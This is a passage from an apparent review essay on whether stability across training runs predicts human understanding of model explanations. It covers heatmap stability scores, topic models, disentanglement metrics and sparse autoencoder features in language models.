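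The human ranking is also somewhat uncertain. People made no mistakes with any method once more than 45% of the pixels were revealed, so only images that showed fewer pixels could separate the methods. Each person also saw the same ten faces under all three methods and could have remembered the answers.

### Stability across retrained networks

None of these studies tested stability across training runs. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores for it. They draw on algorithmic stability, a theory of how much a learning procedure's result depends on any one training example.

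They divide the images into five parts and train five networks, each on all parts except one. For each image, they take the heatmap from the network that never saw it and compare it with the heatmaps from the other four. The distance between two heatmaps is

$$\delta = 1-|\rho|$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which the heatmaps rank the pixels.

Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses only pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly:

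$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\text{mean of }\delta}$$

If the average distance is 0.25, MeGe is 0.8. A high score means that the heatmap hardly depends on whether the image was in the network's training data.

Relative consistency (ReCo) adds pairs in which only one network is right. Since the two networks have reached different answers, their heatmaps should differ. Fel and colleagues look for the threshold distance $\gamma$ that best separates the two kinds of pair:

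$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\;\bigl[A(\gamma)+B(\gamma)-1\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the share of distances up to the threshold $\gamma$ that come from pairs where both networks are right, and $B$ is the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from pairs where only one is right. If $A$ is 90% and $B$ is 70%, the score is 0.6. Perfect separation gives a score of 1.

The bank's unchanging leaflet would score well on maximum sensitivity but not on ReCo. Its MeGe would be perfect, but its distances would all be zero, so no threshold could separate them.

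Both scores still depend on things unrelated to readers. Because the distance ignores the sign of the correlation, two heatmaps that rank the pixels in opposite orders count as identical. Fel and colleagues also point out that methods which multiply their weights by the image can get a better MeGe simply because both heatmaps contain the same image. The published numbers warrant some caution too, because MeGe cannot fall below 0.5 under the formula, yet the paper reports 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. The calculation must have included a step that the formula omits.

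Fel and colleagues checked the scores on 175 networks, including some they had damaged by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. A faithfulness score hardly changed, which makes sense because a heatmap can accurately show how a bad network works.

They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does, generally scored better. On a set of small photographs, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.52 to 0.84 for RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. ReCo barely changed for Grad-CAM (0.64 to 0.67) and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for a variant of it.

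The paper describes 1-Lipschitz networks as a way to make models "more explainable and trustworthy", but its experiments involved no human participants. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), links these networks to explanations that align with human reasoning, though such alignment is closer to plausibility than to comprehension. Apparently, no published study has tested whether people can predict a 1-Lipschitz network better than an ordinary one.

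### Stability scores beside human results

Fel, Cadène and Serre worked on both the stability scores and the experiment with 1,150 people. Five heatmap methods appear in both papers, which allows a rough comparison that neither paper makes. The table lists each method's ReCo score for an ordinary network on small photographs, then its usefulness in the three human tasks, where 1 means no better than having no heatmap.

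| Method | ReCo | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The correlation between ReCo and usefulness is 0.87 for the huskies, 0.03 for the leaves and −0.72 for the foxes. With five methods, none of these correlations is statistically significant, and the two large ones depend almost entirely on Grad-CAM. The stability scores also come from different networks and images than the human results, so the comparison cannot establish whether ReCo predicts comprehension. Testing only one task could have misled a researcher into reporting that stability strongly predicts usefulness (from the huskies) or the opposite (from the foxes).

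Whether SmoothGrad counts as evidence for or against stability also depends on the type of stability measured. It was the only method that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves, and it did best on two of the three metrics from Agarwal and colleagues, which test stability by altering the input. But Fel and colleagues, who measured stability across retrained networks on ImageNet, gave it a ReCo of only 0.02, compared with 0.59 for RISE.

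### Newer studies with ratings and rankings

The older human results concern image classifiers from before 2022, and recent work has done little to extend them. *There is More to Attention* (2025) evaluates heatmaps for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, on faithfulness, stability and plausibility. It measures plausibility by comparing the heatmaps with records of where people looked or pointed in the same images. Even if the stability and plausibility scores agreed, that would not show that people can predict the model's behavior.

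Other recent papers measure which heatmaps people prefer. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four types of heatmap by how intuitive and useful they seemed. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants mark the relevant parts, such as a convex mirror, in seven artworks and then rank heatmaps from seven methods.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) has a design that would better suit a test of stability. It keeps the heatmap method fixed and varies the network's training: ordinary training, training on deliberately perturbed images, or training on perturbed images with added smoothing inside the network. The 65 participants, all graduate students with experience in computer vision, rated whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible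 of three heatmaps shown side by side. These responses all measure perceived understanding. The study could have compared stability with comprehension directly if the students had instead predicted each network's output for new images and the researchers had calculated a stability score for each network's heatmaps.

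## Topic models and disentangled factors

Researchers have come closer to comparing stability with comprehension for two older kinds of learned representation, topic models and disentangled models. A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents. A disentangled model describes an image with a few numbers, each of which should control one visible property. Researchers have scored the stability of both kinds and tested how well people understand them, but mostly in separate studies.

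### What a topic is

A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics, say 70% of one and 30% of another. People usually see only each topic's most probable words. In one model of New York Times articles, a topic's list included "film", "movie", "theater" and "director". The topics come without names, so the reader has to supply a label such as "cinema and theatre".

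Topic models are a good test case because people read the representation itself. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that had used a topic model. Of these, 47 used the model to find categories for people to read.

### Finding the word that does not belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. The researcher takes a topic's five most probable words, adds an intruder and shuffles the six. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people can't spot it just because it is rare. A participant then picks the word that doesn't belong. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", because those words have nothing in common.

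A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP}_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_{k,s}=\omega_k)$$

Here $S$ is the number of participants, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that participant $s$ picked for topic $k$, and $\omega_k$ is the real intruder. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives about 0.17 on average. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic.

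Word intrusion measures people's performance on a task rather than their opinion, but it tests only whether a topic's words make sense as a group. A companion test, topic intrusion, is closer to forward simulation. Participants read a document's title and first sentences, then pick which of four topics the model did not assign to it. The right answer depends on the model, but people can often find it just by knowing what the document is about.

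Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three types of topic model, each fitted to newspaper articles and to Wikipedia with 50, 100 and 150 topics. They compared the results with held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the words in unseen documents. The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in three of the six comparisons, more than either of the other types, but people generally did worst with its topics. Models with higher likelihood tended to have lower precision.

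The test may explain part of this result. The correlated topic model is designed to find topics that often occur together, and Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder could come from a closely related topic. People might then miss it even if they understood the topic. Adding topics also tends to raise likelihood and makes the topics narrower, so the 18 fitted models do not isolate the effect of likelihood. The study did not measure stability, but it did find that likelihood, which researchers had routinely used to evaluate topic models, was a poor guide to which topics people could make sense of.

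### Stable topics and human categories

Fitting a topic model usually starts from random values, and different starting points lead to different topics, as Hosseiny Marani and Baumer, in *A Review of Stability in Topic Modeling*, explain. Hoyle and colleagues measured how different. For each pair of runs, they matched every topic in one run with a topic in the other so as to make the total distance as small as possible:

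$$\mathrm{TD}=\min_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\bigl(\beta_k,\beta'_{\pi(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the number of topics, $\beta_k$ is topic $k$ in one run, and $\beta'_{\pi(k)}$ is its match in the other. The distance $d$ compares the two rankings of words and gives most weight to the top of the list. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for lists with no words in common. CKA would not change if two runs spread the same information over different units, but this score depends on individual topics recurring, and so do the labels a reader gives them.

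In the same study, Hoyle and colleagues compared the topics with categories that people had already given to the documents. They assigned each document to its most probable topic and calculated several scores, including the adjusted Rand index. This index measures agreement between the topics and the human categories on whether each pair of documents belongs together. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

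The study tested five models on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress, with two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics. One was MALLET, a long-established program for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the classical type of topic model, and the other four used neural networks. Each model ran ten times with randomly chosen settings and ten more with fixed settings and different random seeds. MALLET was usually the most stable and the closest to the human categories.

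The link is weaker than this suggests. The table shows the results for models of the bills with 200 topics and the larger vocabulary, when only the seed changed.

| Model | Distance between runs (lower is more stable) | Agreement with human categories |
|---|---|---|
| SCHOLAR+KD | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MALLET | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Contextualized topic model | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 0.79 | 0.04 |

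The least stable model also agreed least with people, but the most stable one came fourth out of five.

Hoyle and colleagues did not correlate stability with agreement, but their published averages allow a rough check. The rank correlation between the two averages about 0.5 across the eight combinations of data and number of topics with the larger vocabulary, whether the settings vary or only the seeds. Without MALLET, it drops to almost zero when the settings vary and to about 0.4 when only the seeds do. More stable models therefore tend to have higher agreement, but MALLET accounts for much of the pattern, and with only five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not significant at the 5% level.

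Another result supports a link between stability and human categories. Hoyle and colleagues pooled the topics from all ten runs, grouped similar ones and averaged each group. The combined model agreed with human categories better than the median single run in 97% of 400 comparisons. Recurring topics may be closer to the categories people use, but averaging would also improve agreement by cancelling random errors in the documents' topic shares.

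No one read the topics in this study, and a model can sort documents much as people do while describing each group with words that readers find obscure. In one run of the Dirichlet-VAE, the top words for a weather topic included "storm", "hurricane" and "winds", while in the most distant run they included "dvorak", "southwestward" and "dissipation". The stability score counts these lists as very different, but a meteorologist who knows the Dvorak technique for estimating a storm's strength would give both the same label. Many other readers would not understand the second list.

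### Stability against people's ratings

Xing, Paul and Carenini (2019), in *Evaluating Topic Quality with Posterior Variability*, compared stability with human judgement topic by topic. They fitted LDA models with 100 topics each to newsgroup posts, Wikipedia articles in simple English and New York Times articles. Five people rated every topic on a four-point scale.

The models used Gibbs sampling, a procedure that keeps redrawing its estimates at random instead of settling on one answer. Xing and colleagues took 100 snapshots from the later part of the process. A topic's stability was the average similarity between its word probabilities in each snapshot and their overall mean:

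$$\mathrm{stability}(k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(\phi_k^{(t)},\bar{\phi}_k\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_k^{(t)}$ is the list of word probabilities in snapshot $t$, $\bar{\phi}_k$ is the mean list, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional.

The correlations between stability and the ratings were 0.23, 0.14 and 0.32. With 100 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so the relationship is probably real but weak. At a correlation of 0.23, stability accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings. A coherence score called NPMI, which measures how often a topic's words occur together in text, had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings.

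Xing and colleagues blame common words. A topic made of them can be very stable because the model always has plenty of evidence for them, but it has no theme. One topic in the New York Times model consisted of words such as "world", "one", "like", "good" and "even", and got the lowest possible rating. Similarly, the comma rule in Popowski and colleagues' feeds was regular but meant nothing to people.

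A different calculation from the same snapshots predicted the ratings much better. For each document, Xing and colleagues measured how much a topic's share fluctuated relative to its average, then calculated how much this fluctuation varied between documents. They expected a good topic to be steady in documents about its subject and erratic elsewhere, and a poor one to fluctuate about equally everywhere. The score's average correlation with the ratings was 0.72. They chose it from three candidates by comparing them on the same ratings, which may slightly inflate the result, but it beat every existing score on all three collections. The best predictor here was therefore how unevenly a topic fluctuated across documents, rather than how stable it was overall.

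This is the most direct evidence on topic models, but it has two limitations. The snapshots came from the sampling process, not from models retrained with new seeds, which might differ more. People also rated the topics instead of using them in a task.

Coherence scores such as NPMI are not a safe replacement for human judgment either. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) compared them with human ratings and word intrusion. According to Hoyle and colleagues, it found that the scores exaggerate the differences between models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds that it is not established how other popular scores, such as the diversity of words across topics, relate to human perception.

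### Repeatable topics that are wrong

*Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) treats topic quality and reliability as fundamentally different properties. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested the difference by defining ten topics, generating 50 collections of artificial documents from them and fitting LDA to each collection 50 times. Because they knew the true topics, they could compare each fit with those topics as well as with the other fits. The fits generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics.

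A reader who saw the same topics in every run could therefore still be misled about what was in the documents.

The study also tested the scores on a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 human-labelled categories. Two of the three stability scores were best when the model had close to 20 topics, but the third score and NPMI showed different patterns. A researcher's conclusion about whether stability tracks human categories could therefore depend on which formula she used to compare topics. Magsarjav and colleagues did not test people.

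### One number for one property

Disentangled models usually work with images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise and a penalty for using more information than necessary. In a disentangled model, changing one of the numbers changes only one visible property of the image.

dSprites, a standard test set, contains simple white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. A perfectly disentangled model would have five sliders, one for each property. In an entangled model, one slider might move the figure diagonally while also shrinking it.

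Researchers can score disentanglement by checking how well each number in a representation matches one true property of the data, but they rarely know those properties outside artificial datasets. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed using stability instead. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), selects models whose factors recur when training is repeated with different random seeds.

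It rests on two assumptions. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) summarises the first as that disentangled models trained on the same data resemble each other, apart from the order and sign of their latent variables, and the second as that entangled models each mix the properties differently. The first has some theoretical support for VAEs, since Rolinek and colleagues had found that the usual way of training them pushes them towards a particular set of axes. The second rests mostly on experiments.

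### How the ranking works

The researcher trains several models for each combination of settings, changing only the seed. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, a program fills in a table $R$ in which the entry $R(a,b)$ is the strength of the relationship between number $a$ in one model and number $b$ in the other, ignoring its sign. The score for the pair is

$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij}=\frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_b I(b)\,\frac{\bigl(\max_a R(a,b)\bigr)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}+\sum_a I(a)\,\frac{\bigl(\max_b R(a,b)\bigr)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

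The indicator $I$ is 1 if a number carries information about the image and 0 if the network has in effect switched it off. The terms $d_a$ and $d_b$ count the informative numbers in each model. Each fraction is large when a number is strongly related to one number in the other model and unrelated to the rest. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

If two models have the same sliders in a different order, every row and column of $R$ contains a single 1 and the score is 1. The bank's two runs from the earlier example differed by a 45-degree rotation and had a CKA of 1. With ordinary correlations in $R$, their UDR is 0.47, because each axis in one run is related to both axes in the other. UDR therefore penalises the change that made the loan officer's labels wrong. Researchers use a similar one-to-one matching to compare the features of sparse autoencoders across runs.

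Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, covering six types of VAE, each trained on three datasets with six settings and 50 seeds per setting. On the two datasets with known properties, they compared UDR's ranking of the models with those from four supervised disentanglement scores. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared models across settings as well as seeds. The supervised scores correlated with each other at only 0.67 on average, so UDR's rankings matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched each other. But UDR's correlation with one supervised score ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the dataset and the type of VAE.

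The only human judgement in the study came from the researchers, who moved the sliders of high-scoring and low-scoring models and looked at the results. In one comparison, two models had similar supervised scores (0.77 and 0.75) but different UDR scores (0.44 and 0.61), and the researchers found the model with the higher UDR visibly cleaner.

They also describe two ways UDR scores can mislead. A model that learns only some of the properties often scores higher than one that learns them all, because current methods tend to get cleaner factors by finding fewer of them. UDR also cannot identify a single good model among many bad ones, because a model must resemble other models to score well.

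Several sets of factors can be equally valid. For example, a model can represent colour as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue and saturation, which Duan and colleagues describe as the intuitive way for humans. If every seed learned red, green and blue, UDR would be high, but a person who wanted a paler orange might struggle to find it by adjusting those three amounts.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

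In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked participants to make a starting image match a target image by moving sliders, one for each dimension of the model's representation. The image changed as they moved the sliders. On dSprites, a match required 90% agreement, and participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

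Fifteen people did the task with dSprites and another fifteen with graphs that combined a straight line and a wave. Each person worked with three models in random order: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders controlled the true properties by design. The disentanglement score in the table is 1 when each number matches exactly one true property. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

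| Data and model | Disentanglement score | Questions completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes, VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes, ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Lines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Lines, VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Lines, ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People completed more questions with the more disentangled models on both datasets. The difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth was clear, while the VAE's differences from either were only marginally significant.

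The two VAEs have the same disentanglement score, yet people found the one for shapes much harder. Interviews suggest that the difference came from the sliders. The VAE for lines had separate sliders for slope and height, which one participant quickly worked out. The VAE for shapes had two sliders that each moved the shape diagonally, which confused a participant. An average score does not show whether the properties a model has separated are the ones a person would look for first.

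Participants can also complete the task without understanding the sliders, by nudging each one and keeping any change that improves the match. Ross and colleagues saw people do this, slowly, with models they could not make sense of. With models they understood, people knew in advance which slider to move and in which direction. In a further study with handwritten digits, participants wrote labels for the sliders as they worked. When the model had learned the digits' identity from labelled data, participants independently described the same slider as "number" or "digit". They wrote few labels for the ordinary autoencoder's sliders.

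An alternative test gave a very different result. Participants saw one image and a set of examples, and judged whether a hidden number was low, medium or high. On the line graphs, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the ground truth, though this difference was not significant after correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. Participants could match pictures by eye without thinking about what the number meant. Some ground-truth properties were impossible to judge this way, since a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that has hardly turned. A researcher who used only this test might have concluded that disentanglement does not help people, or even hurts them.

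### Two links that do not make a chain

Duan and colleagues connect stability with disentanglement, and Ross and colleagues connect disentanglement with human performance. Neither study measured both stability and human performance, so together they don't show that stable factors are easier for people to use.

Two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If stability correlates with disentanglement at $r_1$, and disentanglement correlates with human performance at $r_2$ across the same models, the correlation between stability and performance can lie anywhere in the range

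$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1=0.54$ and $r_2=0.70$, that is from −0.22 to 0.98. The third correlation is certain to be positive only if $r_2$ is above 0.84.

The correlations from the table are 0.94 for shapes and 0.92 for lines, which would be high enough. But each comes from only three models, one of them perfect by design and another chosen because researchers expected it to be hard to interpret. The trained VAEs that UDR ranks differ much less from each other, and a narrower range usually lowers the correlation. The values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ also come from different sets of models, so the formula does not strictly apply.

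UDR and human performance could rise together across models even if the model that scores best on both omits a property of the data. A model that ignores rotation may get a high UDR because it learns fewer properties. It may also be easy to use in interactive reconstruction, because the target is always an image the model can produce, so nobody has to match a rotation. People using it would learn nothing about how the images rotate.

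Newer work has not tested whether such metrics predict human comprehension. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) examines five recommendation models on four datasets, but it measures interpretability with feature attribution methods instead of human participants. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three small human studies of a method that splits an image-and-text model's representations into named concepts. One of them tested plausibility by having 23 participants compare two lists of concepts for each of eight images and say which they preferred.

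Researchers could test this directly with existing materials. Duan and colleagues scored thousands of trained models, and Ross and colleagues' interface runs in a web browser. Researchers could choose 20 models that cover a wide range of UDR but have learned the same number of properties, and give each to a separate group of people. With 20 models, a correlation between UDR and comprehension above about 0.44 would be significant at the 5% level.

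## Sparse autoencoder features across training runs

Researchers also match features across training runs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they use to study the inner workings of language models. An SAE rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that a person can name each feature. Several studies have measured both how often these features recur across random seeds and how accurately a feature's activity can be predicted from a short description. But another language model, rather than a person, almost always makes those predictions.

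### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A language model such as GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, with 768 per token in the smallest GPT-2. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time reveals little.

Let $h$ be the activations for one token. The SAE first encodes them and then rebuilds them:

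$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ has one entry for each feature, often 16,384 or more, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. If the token "loan" activated only a finance feature at strength 5 and a contracts feature at strength 2, the SAE would rebuild the token's activations as five times the first direction plus twice the second, plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

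Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^{2}+\alpha\,S(z)$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for using many features at once. A popular variant called TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Neither part of the formula refers to human concepts, so a well-trained SAE may have features that nobody can name.

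A new seed changes only the SAE's starting values, and the language model stays the same.

### Matching features between runs

Both SAEs describe the same activations, so their feature directions lie in the same space and researchers can compare them directly. Only the order of the features is arbitrary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

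Most studies count two features as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But matched features can still point in directions up to 46 degrees apart. The 45-degree rotation that made the loan officer's labels wrong would narrowly count as a match.

A program can pair the features in two ways. One-to-one matching, as for topics, gives every feature its own partner. Nearest matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, even if that feature already has a partner. Suppose one SAE has separate features for dates in March and dates in April, while the other has a single feature for dates in spring. The March and April features could both have the spring feature as their nearest match, but one-to-one matching could pair only one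 of them with it.

In practice, it makes little difference whether features are matched one-to-one or each to its nearest counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used one-to-one matching and found essentially the same share of matches with the nearest rule. They counted a feature as shared only if its decoder direction and its encoder direction, which determines when the feature activates, both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

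### The reappearance probability

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gave each feature its own stability score. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and chose one run as the anchor. For each feature $i$ of the anchor, they calculated the share of the other $N=95$ runs that contain a match:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\,\cos\bigl(e_i,\,e_j^{(r)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

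Here $e_i$ is the feature's direction in the anchor and $e_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $r$.

A feature is stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A feature with a match in 90 of the 95 runs scores 0.947, just below the cut-off for stable, and one more match would raise it to 0.958. The difference between 90 and 91 is not meaningful in itself, because the match count of a feature with a true probability of 0.95 would vary by about two either way by chance.

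About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Comparing only these two groups leaves out the 38% in between, which can make the relationship between stability and other properties look stronger than it is across all features.

### A language model as the reader

To calculate a detection score, a language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "words related to peace and calmness". A language model then reads the description and new texts, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. The score is usually the share of correct judgments. This test is forward simulation of a single feature, but because a language model takes the person's place, it measures only whether the description contains enough information for that model.

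Detection scores from different studies are not comparable. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 texts where the feature was active and 100 where it was not, so guessing would score 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues used 14 texts per feature. By their description, 12 of these came from places where the feature was active, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would score 0.86. If their description reverses the proportions, always answering "no" would score 0.71. In either case, a score of 0.7 is no better than giving the same answer every time.

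### Detection scores of shared and unshared features

Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared between two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The size of the language model may not explain the difference, because the Llama SAEs also had four times as many features, and overlap on Pythia fell as the number of features increased. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no match in any other run.

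Features that recurred in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared features scored about 0.9. One, with a score of 0.91, was active on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal language. Another, at 0.865, marked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their high scores, so they may not be typical. Anyone who studied only one run would have missed some of these features.

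Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, using Qwen3-32B to write the descriptions and judge the texts. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score. Stable and unstable features also received different kinds of descriptions. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the descriptions of features with a detection score above 0.7.

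| Word in the description | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable feature responded to "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one responded to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions of 100 features, half stable and half unstable, GPT-5 classified 88 correctly.

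Anyone who can read can check for a surface pattern such as a word starting with "Tor", and might find that easier than deciding whether a phrase expresses purpose. The instability of these features is therefore weak evidence that people would struggle to understand them.

The factor of 4.5 also exaggerates the overall gap. The keyword analysis covered 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features with scores above 0.7. If Gerasimov and colleagues scored every feature in the anchor run, these counts imply that about 64% of unstable features and 77% of stable ones scored above 0.7. A second set of stability figures in the paper, apparently for the same setting, gives 78% and 89%.

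How often a feature is active could account for some of the difference. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, and the SAE and the describing model both have fewer examples of a rare feature to learn from. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. It used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would be stable, and scored 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Frequency alone scored 0.610.

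Stable features contribute more to the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the rebuilt activations, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features activate less often. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. This is evidence that stable features are more faithful, but it doesn't show that they are easier to understand.

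### The control with a random language model

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. The share of stable features fell sharply and stayed low across a wide range of matching thresholds, but many features still got high detection scores.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such scores can change little when a model's weights are randomised. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions with random weights. Their main measure was fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the scorer judges whether highlighted tokens fit the description. Scores for trained and random models were often similar, particularly for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance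 only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

That last result suggests that the scores stay high because a random network still responds consistently to the same word. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on one word, and a describing model can identify the word. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models were concentrated on one or a few tokens. Features became more varied in later layers in the trained models, but not in the random ones.

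Training the SAE itself may also matter less than expected. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values. When the encoder was frozen, random directions determined when each feature was active, yet about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

A high detection score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, not that the language model learned anything. Stability is a better test for learned structure. The abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check", and the random-model control supports its use as a null check.

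The random GPT-2 control also counts against using stability to measure comprehension. Suppose one of its features is active whenever the word "firm" appears. Someone told this could predict almost perfectly when the feature is active, even if the feature never appeared in another run. She would understand the feature correctly but learn nothing from it about how a working language model processes text.

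Stability can also come from the training procedure. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had successfully matched features between those SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature can fail to recur even though the language model is unchanged, because an SAE may have several equally good ways to describe the same activations. Suppose some of the activations vary within a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point in it. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works just as well, but each new direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest old one, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, below the threshold for a match. SAEs trained from two seeds could learn different sets, and all three features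 would count as unstable even though the plane was the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, but the directions learned in different runs covered more similar regions than chance would produce.

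GPT-2 showed signs of the same thing. The directions that best summarised one run's unstable features fitted those of other runs almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

The overlap is less striking than in the artificial example because the region is much larger. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of the variation in features pointing in arbitrary directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that their evidence does not prove every unstable feature arises this way.

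As in Sankaran's image networks, a stable subspace is of little help to a person who has learned names for individual directions.

### Whether consistency should be a priority

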